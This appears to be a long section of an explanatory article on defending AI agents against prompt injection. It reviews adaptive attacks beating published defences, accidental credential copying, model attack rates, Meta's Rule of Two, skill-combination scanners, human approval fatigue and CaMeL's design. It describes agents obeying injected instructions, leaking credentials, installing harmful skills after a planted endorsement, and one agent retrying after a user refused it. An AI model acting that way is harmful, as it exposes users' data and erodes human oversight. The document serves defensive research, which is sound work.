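| None | 7.8% | 87.5% | 11.4% | 81.2% |
| Markers around tool results | 7.0% | 78.8% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 0% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| Injection detector | 0% | 43.8% | 1.5% | 47.9% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 3.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 83.3% |

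On the smaller set, repeating the user's request stopped every attack, but the agent failed three-quarters of its normal tasks. On the larger set, the agent worked normally again, but attacks succeeded again too. An agent that does very little will leak little data, so a low attack success rate can be interpreted only together with the share of normal tasks the agent completes.

These attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and keep changing the text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers. The researchers used automated methods that repeatedly tested new wordings and built on the most successful ones. They also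 ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the 12 defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained with a version of SecAlign, rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Marking the trusted text and repeating the user's request had held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but both defences failed against adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. The injection detector from Protect AI, the company whose detector had done so well in the banking study, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and PIGuard, the most resistant detector, let through 71%.

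Many successful injections resembled ordinary office procedure, such as a rule requiring the agent to complete an extra step before the user's task. A detector can't block such text without also blocking many genuine messages, a problem Copilot's classifier also had. Repeating the user's request didn't help either, because the agent treated the extra step as part of fulfilling it.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in every one.

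The test was demanding because Nasr and colleagues allowed large amounts of computing power, and the search could use a detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees no score and usually doesn't learn why an attack failed, so the 96% isn't the chance that one email will work. But an attacker can often open an account with the same product and practice attacks there, as Cato's researchers did when their AI agents adjusted attacks to Copilot's refusals. Detectors are still worth using because they stop careless attackers, but that isn't a good reason to let an agent both handle confidential data and write to outsiders.

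### Leaks with no attacker

All these experiments involve an attacker who is trying to steal the secret. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an attacker. They gave the agents 147 tasks and access to eight MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, a web browser and shell commands. They put fake credentials in material the agents could read, then checked whether an agent that read a credential in one place later wrote it somewhere else.

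Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, so it could hardly avoid copying the credentials. Li and colleagues counted these separately. Their main measure covers tasks that asked for something new, such as a summary, report or script, where the agent could have left the credentials out. The five models included them anyway in the following shares of runs:

| Model | Runs with credentials that the agent could have left out |
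|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% |

MiniMax-M2.7 was also the best of the five at completing its tasks, so doing the work well didn't prevent leaks. The data's route mattered more than the model. Counting both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 passed on credentials in 74% of runs that moved material from a web page into local storage, but in none where it came across them while doing something else. Li and colleagues suggest that agents often copy a page's contents without filtering them, whereas a database query can leave out a sensitive column.

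A secret can therefore move from one tool to another without an injection, because the agent needs only a read, a write and a task that connects them. In most of these tests, though, the credentials ended up in another file, database or script belonging to the same user, so the percentages don't measure leaks to outsiders. The same behavior would cause such a leak if the agent posted its report on a public page.

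An injection lets an attacker choose which data to take and where to send it, whereas an accidental leak exposes whatever the agent happens to copy. An injection detector can't prevent accidental leaks, because they don't involve an injection.

Instructions work better against accidents than against attacks, because attackers try to get around them. Detailed rules with examples cut GPT-5.4's rate of avoidable copying from 13.9% to 0.3%, with no loss of useful work. A short reminder about privacy reduced it much less. On MiniMax-M2.7, even the detailed rules left copying of all kinds in 27% of runs, down from 51%.

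Li and colleagues also tried software that removed known credentials from whatever the agent was about to write. In 39 paired runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web-page route, this lowered the leak rate from 79.5% to 51.3%. In all their experiments, they detected leaks by matching the credential's text, so they would have missed any secret that an agent encoded or reworded.

### Rates for newer models

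GPT-4o and the small open models in Rahman and Kim's experiment are old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the testing reports released with new models, and these results have improved a great deal.

In February 2026, Anthropic published results for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. In May, attacks on a browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's account of that model's card. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents with the later Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios.

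On a broader injection test by the security company Gray Swan, which allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of this kind. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

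OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model resists. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) notes that in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Results depend heavily on the test. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the known attacks through connected services, but only 91% in a harder test with search and function calls. Because the companies use different tests and count attempts differently, their figures don't show whose model is safer.

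### What a low rate means after many attempts

If each attack has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

GPT-6 Sol's score for indirect injections implies that a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 2.87%. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be 52% after 25 independent attempts and 95% after 100.

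Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If they were independent, 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 at 17.8% each would have been practically certain to succeed at least once. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

An average rate is also ambiguous. A rate of 3% might mean that every attack works 3% of the time, or that 3% of attacks work almost every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed message doesn't help an attacker, but anyone who finds a working one can use it against every customer of the product. The five checksum paraphrases came close to this pattern, since two apparently always worked and two never did.

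Tests of ChatGPT have produced very different results. Rahman and Kim tried four of their attacks on the finished product, which has protections that the bare model lacks, and it leaked the secret in none of the 48 valid trials. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) measured how often a planted page could take over a version that ran on ChatGPT 5.3. One established technique worked in 4 of 136 attempts and a new one in 121 of 168. They counted takeovers rather than leaks, but in a separate demonstration on ChatGPT 5.2 they also extracted an invented birthday through a web address. Rahman and Kim's 48 trials therefore show little more than that ChatGPT resisted the particular pages they used.

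A score of zero has the same limit. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, and an attacker will look for attacks they don't cover.

Sometimes an agent scores well because it never reaches the planted text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, found that attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 60% of trials when the injection was in the first tool result and 10% when it was in the third. In most of the trials with the injection in the third result, the agent finished its task before reaching it. No attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, partly because the model called fewer tools.

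Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a model is more careful during tests, its measured leak rate will be lower than the rate its users experience. Nobody has shown that this affects the injection scores.

Lower rates reduce harm. Suppose 10,000 people's browser agents each read one planted page. An attacker could expect to take over about 3,150 of them at the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and about 50 at the 0.5% rate with safeguards. These expected numbers are the same whether or not the attempts are independent. The harm from the 50 takeovers depends on which data those agents can read and where they can send it.

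## Meta's Rule of Two: withholding one of three capabilities

Even if some injections will always get through, a designer can limit what a hijacked agent can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models. It asks developers to withhold at least one of three capabilities from an agent until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections.

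### The rule

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- untrusted input, meaning that it processes text an attacker might have written, such as incoming email or web pages
- sensitive access, meaning that it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- the power to act, meaning that it can communicate externally or change state, for example by overwriting a file or making a payment

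A new session starts with an empty context. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says it must not run autonomously and needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes a 2019 guideline that lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser can't avoid untrustworthy input, so its programmers have to use a safer language or run the code in a sandbox. Agents that read email or the web face a similar constraint, and their developers usually have to restrict what the agents can access or do.

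Meta also drew on the lethal trifecta, but its rule covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and changing state as well as communicating. It therefore applies to an injected agent that deletes records or pays a false invoice without leaking anything.

### What the email assistant loses

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could cause it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the user loses something different depending on which one is removed.

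To remove untrusted input, the developer lets Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, which keeps the spam out of the context. But Email-Bot then can't help with a new customer's enquiry or a recruiter's first message, which may be the mail that most needs sorting. The filter also has to cover old mail, since strangers wrote some of it. It fails if a friend forwards a stranger's text or loses control of their account. This version still mixes sensitivity, so its safety depends entirely on the filter.

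Removing sensitive access leaves an assistant that can read strangers' messages and send mail but has no private data. Meta's example is a bot in a test environment. An email assistant would lose most of its usefulness, because the inbox is the private data. A company could still use such a bot to answer enquiries sent to a public address, as long as each enquiry gets its own session, because one customer's message may need to be kept confidential from the next.

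The developer can remove the power to act by letting Email-Bot read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The user loses automatic replies to anyone new. This version keeps the most useful features, but the developer has to find every external write, including image loads in a browser, which leaked data from Copilot.

Meta's other examples also narrow a capability without removing it. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's details, so a person confirms every booking, and the assistant visits only addresses from trusted sources. Claude's web tool had a similar but looser limit, which Paul's site bypassed. A research assistant browses freely in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to internal systems reads only material from approved authors, much like GitHub's lockdown mode.

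An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might research a topic on the open web, then gain access to internal systems and lose the ability to communicate. This switch has to be one-way because the private data stays in the context. Any injection from the web also stays there and could make the agent delete internal records, so the developer has to block changes of state as well as communication.

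### Scanning a set of tools

Software can check a rule like this before an agent runs. Someone labels each tool with its capabilities, and the software checks whether the agent's tools together have a forbidden combination. Meta suggests that MCP tools could declare which of the three properties they involve, so that the developer's policy can determine whether an action succeeds, fails or requires approval.

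Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, built a scanner called SkillReact for agent skills, the kind of download that carried the attacks on Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork. The scanner searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities. If $\text{Cap}(s)$ is the set of capabilities that skill $s$ has, the scanner flags a set of skills $S$ when their combined capabilities include everything in a forbidden pattern $F$:

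$$F \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in S} \text{Cap}(s).$$

For example, the scanner passes an expense tracker that reads files and a messaging skill that uses the network when it checks each one alone. It flags the two together because an agent with both can read a file and send it out.

The researchers defined ten patterns and scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry:

| Pattern | Capabilities that complete it | Share of flagged pairs | Real risks among 20 checked |
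|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send over the network | 71.6% | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, send over the network | 37.8% | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, send over the network | 28.8% | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, send over the network | 14.9% | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, send over the network | 6.3% | 3 |
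| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | 2.5% | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 2.2% | 5 |
| Dropper | Use the network, write files, start programs | 1.7% | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, send over the network, start programs | 1.7% | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept network connections, start programs | 0.1% | 1 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can match several patterns. Environment variables are settings that programs inherit, and they often include access keys. A dropper downloads a harmful program and runs it, while a reverse shell gives an outsider control of the machine. The "lethal trifecta" pattern leaves out untrusted content, which depends on what the agent reads rather than which skills it has. The rest of the pattern is a form of sensitivity mixing.

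### How common the combinations were

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 each matched a forbidden pattern on their own, so scanning skills individually can catch them. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and Wang and colleagues found that 47,075 of those pairs, or 22%, matched at least one forbidden pattern.

Many of these matches were false alarms. The scanner looks for telltale words and code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill uses credentials. To estimate how many matches were genuine, the researchers sampled 20 from each pattern. Two language models assessed each match, then a single person, who had already seen the models' verdicts, made the final decision. After weighting for how common each pattern was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). That is about 14,400 matches, or roughly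 4% of all pairs if a pair's matches tend to be genuine or false together.

Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs. At these rates, the scanner would flag about ten of them, and about two would be real risks. Wang and colleagues propose a check at installation that reports only the patterns a new skill adds to the existing set. The check blocks critical patterns, warns about the others, and takes under a millisecond. A user who keeps seeing false warnings may still learn to ignore them.

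A "real risk" here means a plausible one. The researchers tested separately whether models would carry out such attacks, and no injection succeeded. In 81 trials with simplified skills, models attempted the forbidden action 17 times, always because the user's request had called for it. None of those attempts occurred in the 27 trials that used an injection. Another 17 trials with an injection in a file also produced no attempts.

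Direct requests worked much better. With 13 pairs of real skills that matched the dropper pattern, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials. But a control experiment on six other models suggests that the skills were not the cause. Those models agreed to the same request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a dropper pair. The scan therefore shows which actions an agent can take, but provides little evidence about whether an attacker can trigger them.

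*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv et al., 2026) provides better evidence that outsiders can exploit real combinations of skills. The researchers' scanner checks whether one skill's output can reach another. Among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, it found two dangerous combinations, and the researchers built working attacks for both. One combined a skill that monitors news feeds with a diagnostic skill that holds a login token. An attacker's item in the feed could make the agent run the diagnostic on the attacker's server, which then received the token. The attack worked in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

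Two is far fewer than 14,400, mainly because Gandhi and colleagues required a traceable route and a working attack, whereas Wang and colleagues required only the capabilities an attack needs. The samples also came from different sources, and nobody knows how many combinations the stricter scanner missed.

### What a list of capabilities misses

An agent may act on a skill's output even when the skill itself has no dangerous capability. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three ways this can happen, using simulated environments where they could check whether harm had occurred.

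In 150 cases, one skill could only find things, such as files or devices, and another could change them. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent changed the target that the first skill had found. With only one skill, this happened in at most 1.4% of trials on average. With both skills and a neutrally worded task, the average rose to 33.6%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. All the models had the same skills, so a capability scan would have given the same warning for each.

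In another test, agents were asked to install a harmful skill. Five models did so in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% when a security-review skill had first endorsed the installation. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 100%. The reviewing skill only returned text, so there would have been nothing for a capability scan to flag.

The effect was weaker when agents decided whether to approve a risky request. They approved 15.7% of requests after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after reading related background, and 34.0% after another skill gave a favourable assessment that was explicitly not an authorisation.

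This makes it harder to decide what counts as untrusted input under the Rule of Two. A developer may treat an installed skill as trusted because the user chose it, but the skill's output can steer the agent much as a stranger's email can. The output is especially risky if the skill passes on text from outside.

### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to that label for agents that read untrusted input and can change state. Such an agent can do damage without access to private data, and an exception for this pair would complicate the rule.

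Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without sensitive access can still write and communicate, but only in an environment like a tight sandbox. Willison reports that Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

With this reply, the rule still holds, but it is stricter than it first appears. An assistant with access only to a public discussion page has no private data, but it can post abuse under its user's name, so the user's account is arguably a sensitive system. The assistant then has all three properties and needs supervision. Anyone applying the rule has to decide which systems count as sensitive, and may get that wrong.

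### Accidents, and agents that need everything

An agent with sensitive access and the power to act can also leak data by mistake, as the agents in *MCPHunt* did when they copied credentials into reports. The other two permitted combinations offer some protection against such accidents, because the agent either has no confidential data or can't send it to an outsider. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and recommends using it alongside the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires.

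A more practical objection is that people often want an agent for work that needs all three properties. A support agent, for example, reads strangers' tickets, looks up customer records and replies. Meta recommends supervising such agents, but concedes that some popular uses won't fit, such as background processes that nobody watches. It hopes other AI systems will eventually do the supervising.

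Meta's own examples restrict the missing capability without removing it entirely. The travel assistant still makes bookings, and Email-Bot still sends mail. This makes the rule more usable, but its protection then depends on how good the restriction is, whether that is a list of trusted recipients, a filter on authors, or a person who reads the draft. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against injection, citing the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

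### Sessions that share a memory

The rule limits each session separately, so a developer might let one session read strangers' mail and another send messages. As with two agents that share a memory, this fails if the second session reads notes that the first one saved, because those notes can contain an injection from the mail.

In the other combination that Gandhi and colleagues found, one skill searched the records of an agent's past sessions and another posted messages to Slack. In an earlier session, the agent had read a GitHub issue containing a hidden instruction, and the instruction remained in the stored history. When a later session searched that history, the instruction returned to the context along with private business information and a billing key. GPT-5.2-Codex tried to post to Slack without authorisation in 2 of 12 runs, and GLM-5 followed the instruction in 7 of 12.

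The Rule of Two can handle this if the developer applies it strictly. Saving a note changes state, so a session with untrusted input and sensitive access shouldn't be able to save one. But many developers wouldn't count saving to an agent's own memory as a state change, and an agent that can't remember anything is much less useful. The alternative is to record where each note came from and treat the note as untrusted or confidential in later sessions, as FIDES and ChainCaps do with labels.

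### How well people supervise

When an agent has all three properties, the rule's protection usually depends on a person approving the agent's actions. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and several 2026 studies suggest that this is common.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. In a more informative test, which used commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

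Anthropic made this automatic review the default for most individual and team plans. The company has a commercial interest in agents working longer without interruption, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large. The classifier still missed about one in nine dangerous commands, and an attacker who can study it may get more past it, as Nasr and colleagues showed with injection detectors.

User review can fail for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found problems with user review in 105. In 80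 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

A careful reviewer can also approve a leak because the approval prompt leaves out the evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injection makes the agent copy the individual invoices into a report, and the agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the approval prompt doesn't show that the agent put the invoices into the file several steps earlier.

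The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
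| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the summary. These volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than a real user would, which probably kept them alert. Even so, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best prompt.

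Most products show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical approval prompt contains only a raw command on a single line.

Asking for approval less often might preserve reviewers' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. But software that checked only the recipient and the file name would treat sending the auditor's report as low-impact. The same document notes that attackers may tire reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and watching for those who have stopped asking questions. A company could arrange this more easily than a person using an agent alone.

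Software outside the model also has to enforce the approval. Gandhi and colleagues rate instructing the agent to ask first as only partial protection, because an injection can override that instruction. For the Slack attack, they replaced the sending skill with one that had its own permission setting. The user could then require approval for every Slack message without having to approve all other commands too.

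People may be better at judging a whole plan than individual prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual prompts, and infers that they read the plans more carefully. Some of those rejections must simply be disagreements about how to do the work. Reviewing a plan also replaces dozens of decisions with one, but approval protects the user only if nothing the agent reads afterwards can change the plan.

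## CaMeL: fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, protects an agent's plan by having a model write it as a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assume an attacker can fool any language model, so they use ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do.

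### Two models and an interpreter

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the idea of dividing an assistant between two models. One model, the planner, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees the text of an email, file or web page. The other, the quarantined model, reads that text and has no tools. When the quarantined model writes a summary, software stores it under a name. The planner can use that name to have the summary shown to the user, but never reads the summary itself.

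CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan:

1. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return the fact in a set format, such as an email address.
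3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels on the call's inputs and allows or refuses the call.

Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, which gave CaMeL its name (Capabilities for Machine Learning). If the program computes a value $v$ from values $u_1, \dots, u_n$, then

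$$\text{sources}(v) = \bigcup_i \text{sources}(u_i), \qquad \text{readers}(v) = \bigcap_i \text{readers}(u_i).$$

A summary of two files therefore has both files as sources, and only people who may read both files may read the summary. A policy can then refuse to send $v$ to anyone outside $\text{readers}(v)$. The agent's tools still mix sensitivity, but the interpreter checks the data in each write against that write's audience. An agent with access to a mailbox can thus still post data that didn't come from the mailbox.

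David C found that language models have no slot where data can never become code. The planner's program also supplies one. It works like a parameterised database query, and the quarantined model only fills in its blanks.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that CaMeL could improve privacy. Extracting a fact is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planner would then see the user's request but not their files.

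### Sending Bob the document he asked for

The CaMeL paper's main example, which Willison relays, is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. A planner might write this program:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes("latest")
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
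address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, format="email")
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner doesn't know the title or the address when it writes this, and never learns them. As the program runs, the interpreter labels each value:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared file that others at the meeting can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
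| `title` and `address` | The notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, and the notes that supplied the title | Those at the meeting who can already open the document |

Suppose the policy for `send_email` allows an attachment to be sent to anyone who may read it and requires the user's approval otherwise. If Bob can already open the document, the interpreter sends the email without asking the user. If he can't, which may be why he asked for it, the interpreter asks the user to approve sending it to his address.

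### Attacks on the plan and attacks on values

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to search the mailbox for passwords and email them to an outsider. In an ordinary agent, this text would enter the context of the model that chooses the next tool call. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads it. Even if that model follows the instruction, it can't search the mailbox, and the fixed plan has no step that does, so the attack fails without any policy.

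The attacker could instead write that Bob has a new address, and give their own. The program then runs exactly the five steps that the planner wrote, but `address` holds the attacker's address. Willison's original two-model design would have sent the document, a flaw he says he learned about from the CaMeL paper. CaMeL's interpreter finds that the attacker isn't one of the document's permitted readers, so it doesn't send the document unless the user approves the address.

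*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on the plan from attacks on values by the tools an attacker needs. An attack on the plan (a control-flow attack) needs a tool call that the user's task doesn't involve. An attack on values (a data-flow attack) uses only the calls the task already makes and changes the values passed to them, so removing unnecessary tools doesn't prevent it.

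Some attacks that change values also pass a policy on who may read the data. If the attacker replaces the document's title in the notes with that of another file Bob may read, Bob receives the wrong document, and the user's task fails even though nothing has leaked. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, because the user named the boss, but it can rewrite the message. The boss could then receive a false request that appears to come from the user.

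Policies that check where data came from can stop some of these attacks. One of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo's simulated bank lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much protection the fixed plan gives by itself. AgentDojo's bank has 16 user tasks and nine attacks, which make 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task. For instance, an injection can't send money if the user asked only for a summary of recent payments. In the other 47, the program might contain every tool call the attack needs, so protection depends on the policies or on the quarantined model resisting the injection.

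One of the 97 tasks was an exception. It told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't know what the instructions would be, so it wrote a loop that read each one and called whichever tool it named. Although the plan was fixed, it allowed any tool call, and two attacks succeeded this way with policies turned off.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the guarantee. It defines a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, depending on the values the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can't depart from a plan that is based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An agent is CaMeL-secure under a set of policies if it has control-flow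 integrity and software enforces the policies on every tool call.

Planted text can affect which of the planner's branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a branch. This is true for any wording of the injection, so an adaptive search like the one by Nasr and colleagues can't find a phrasing that adds a tool call to the plan.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The user's request is trustworthy.** CaMeL would not have stopped the Anthropic test in which an employee pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code, because the planner would have written the theft into the program.
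- **The labels are correct.** Each tool has to report who wrote its data and who may read it. This can vary within a single result. The description of a calendar event is trustworthy if the user wrote it, for example, but not if someone else did.
- **The policies forbid every flow that the user would want stopped.** Without policies, CaMeL protects only the plan.
- **The interpreter notices whenever one value influences another.** It misses some cases.

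*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also doesn't check what the assistant tells its user. A prompt injection can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the user may act on it.

### CaMeL among six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the CaMeL paper, collected six ways to build agents that resist injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In these designs, the researchers give up the aim of a general-purpose agent, which they think can't be made reliably safe with current language models.

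| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything | What goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | How the agent treats that one document |
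| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted values by name only | The values |
| Code, then execute | A planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The query made from the prompt |

CaMeL is an example of the "code, then execute" pattern. The pattern alone leaves values open to attack, and CaMeL adds labels and policies to it. Map-reduce suits fewer kinds of tasks but is simpler. If a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, the worst outcome is that a malicious file is sent to the accounts department.

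### Results on AgentDojo

In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Two injections succeeded, and Garby and colleagues explain why neither broke the guarantee. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had rewritten, a case CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews to its user, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the answer contained the attacker's text.

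Other groups have since run CaMeL themselves. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, used it as the baseline for an extension, and *SecureClaw* (2026) compared it with a competing defence. Both found that it completed far fewer tasks, as did Garby and colleagues:

| Test | Normal tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
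| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, bank only, policies on | 18 of 48 runs (38%) on each of two models | None |
| Garby and colleagues, bank only, policies off | About twice as many | A few |

He and colleagues also found that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed about 20% fewer tasks than an undefended agent and used about five times as many tokens.

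The tests had similar results for security but different results for usefulness. Part of the difference comes from the planner. In the tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted, and they expect a stronger model to do better. Another part comes from whether the planner has a description of the format of each tool's results, which it needs because it writes the code to process a result before seeing one. AgentDojo doesn't supply these descriptions. Debenedetti and colleagues added them, and Peters-Gill and colleagues couldn't get reasonable performance without them.

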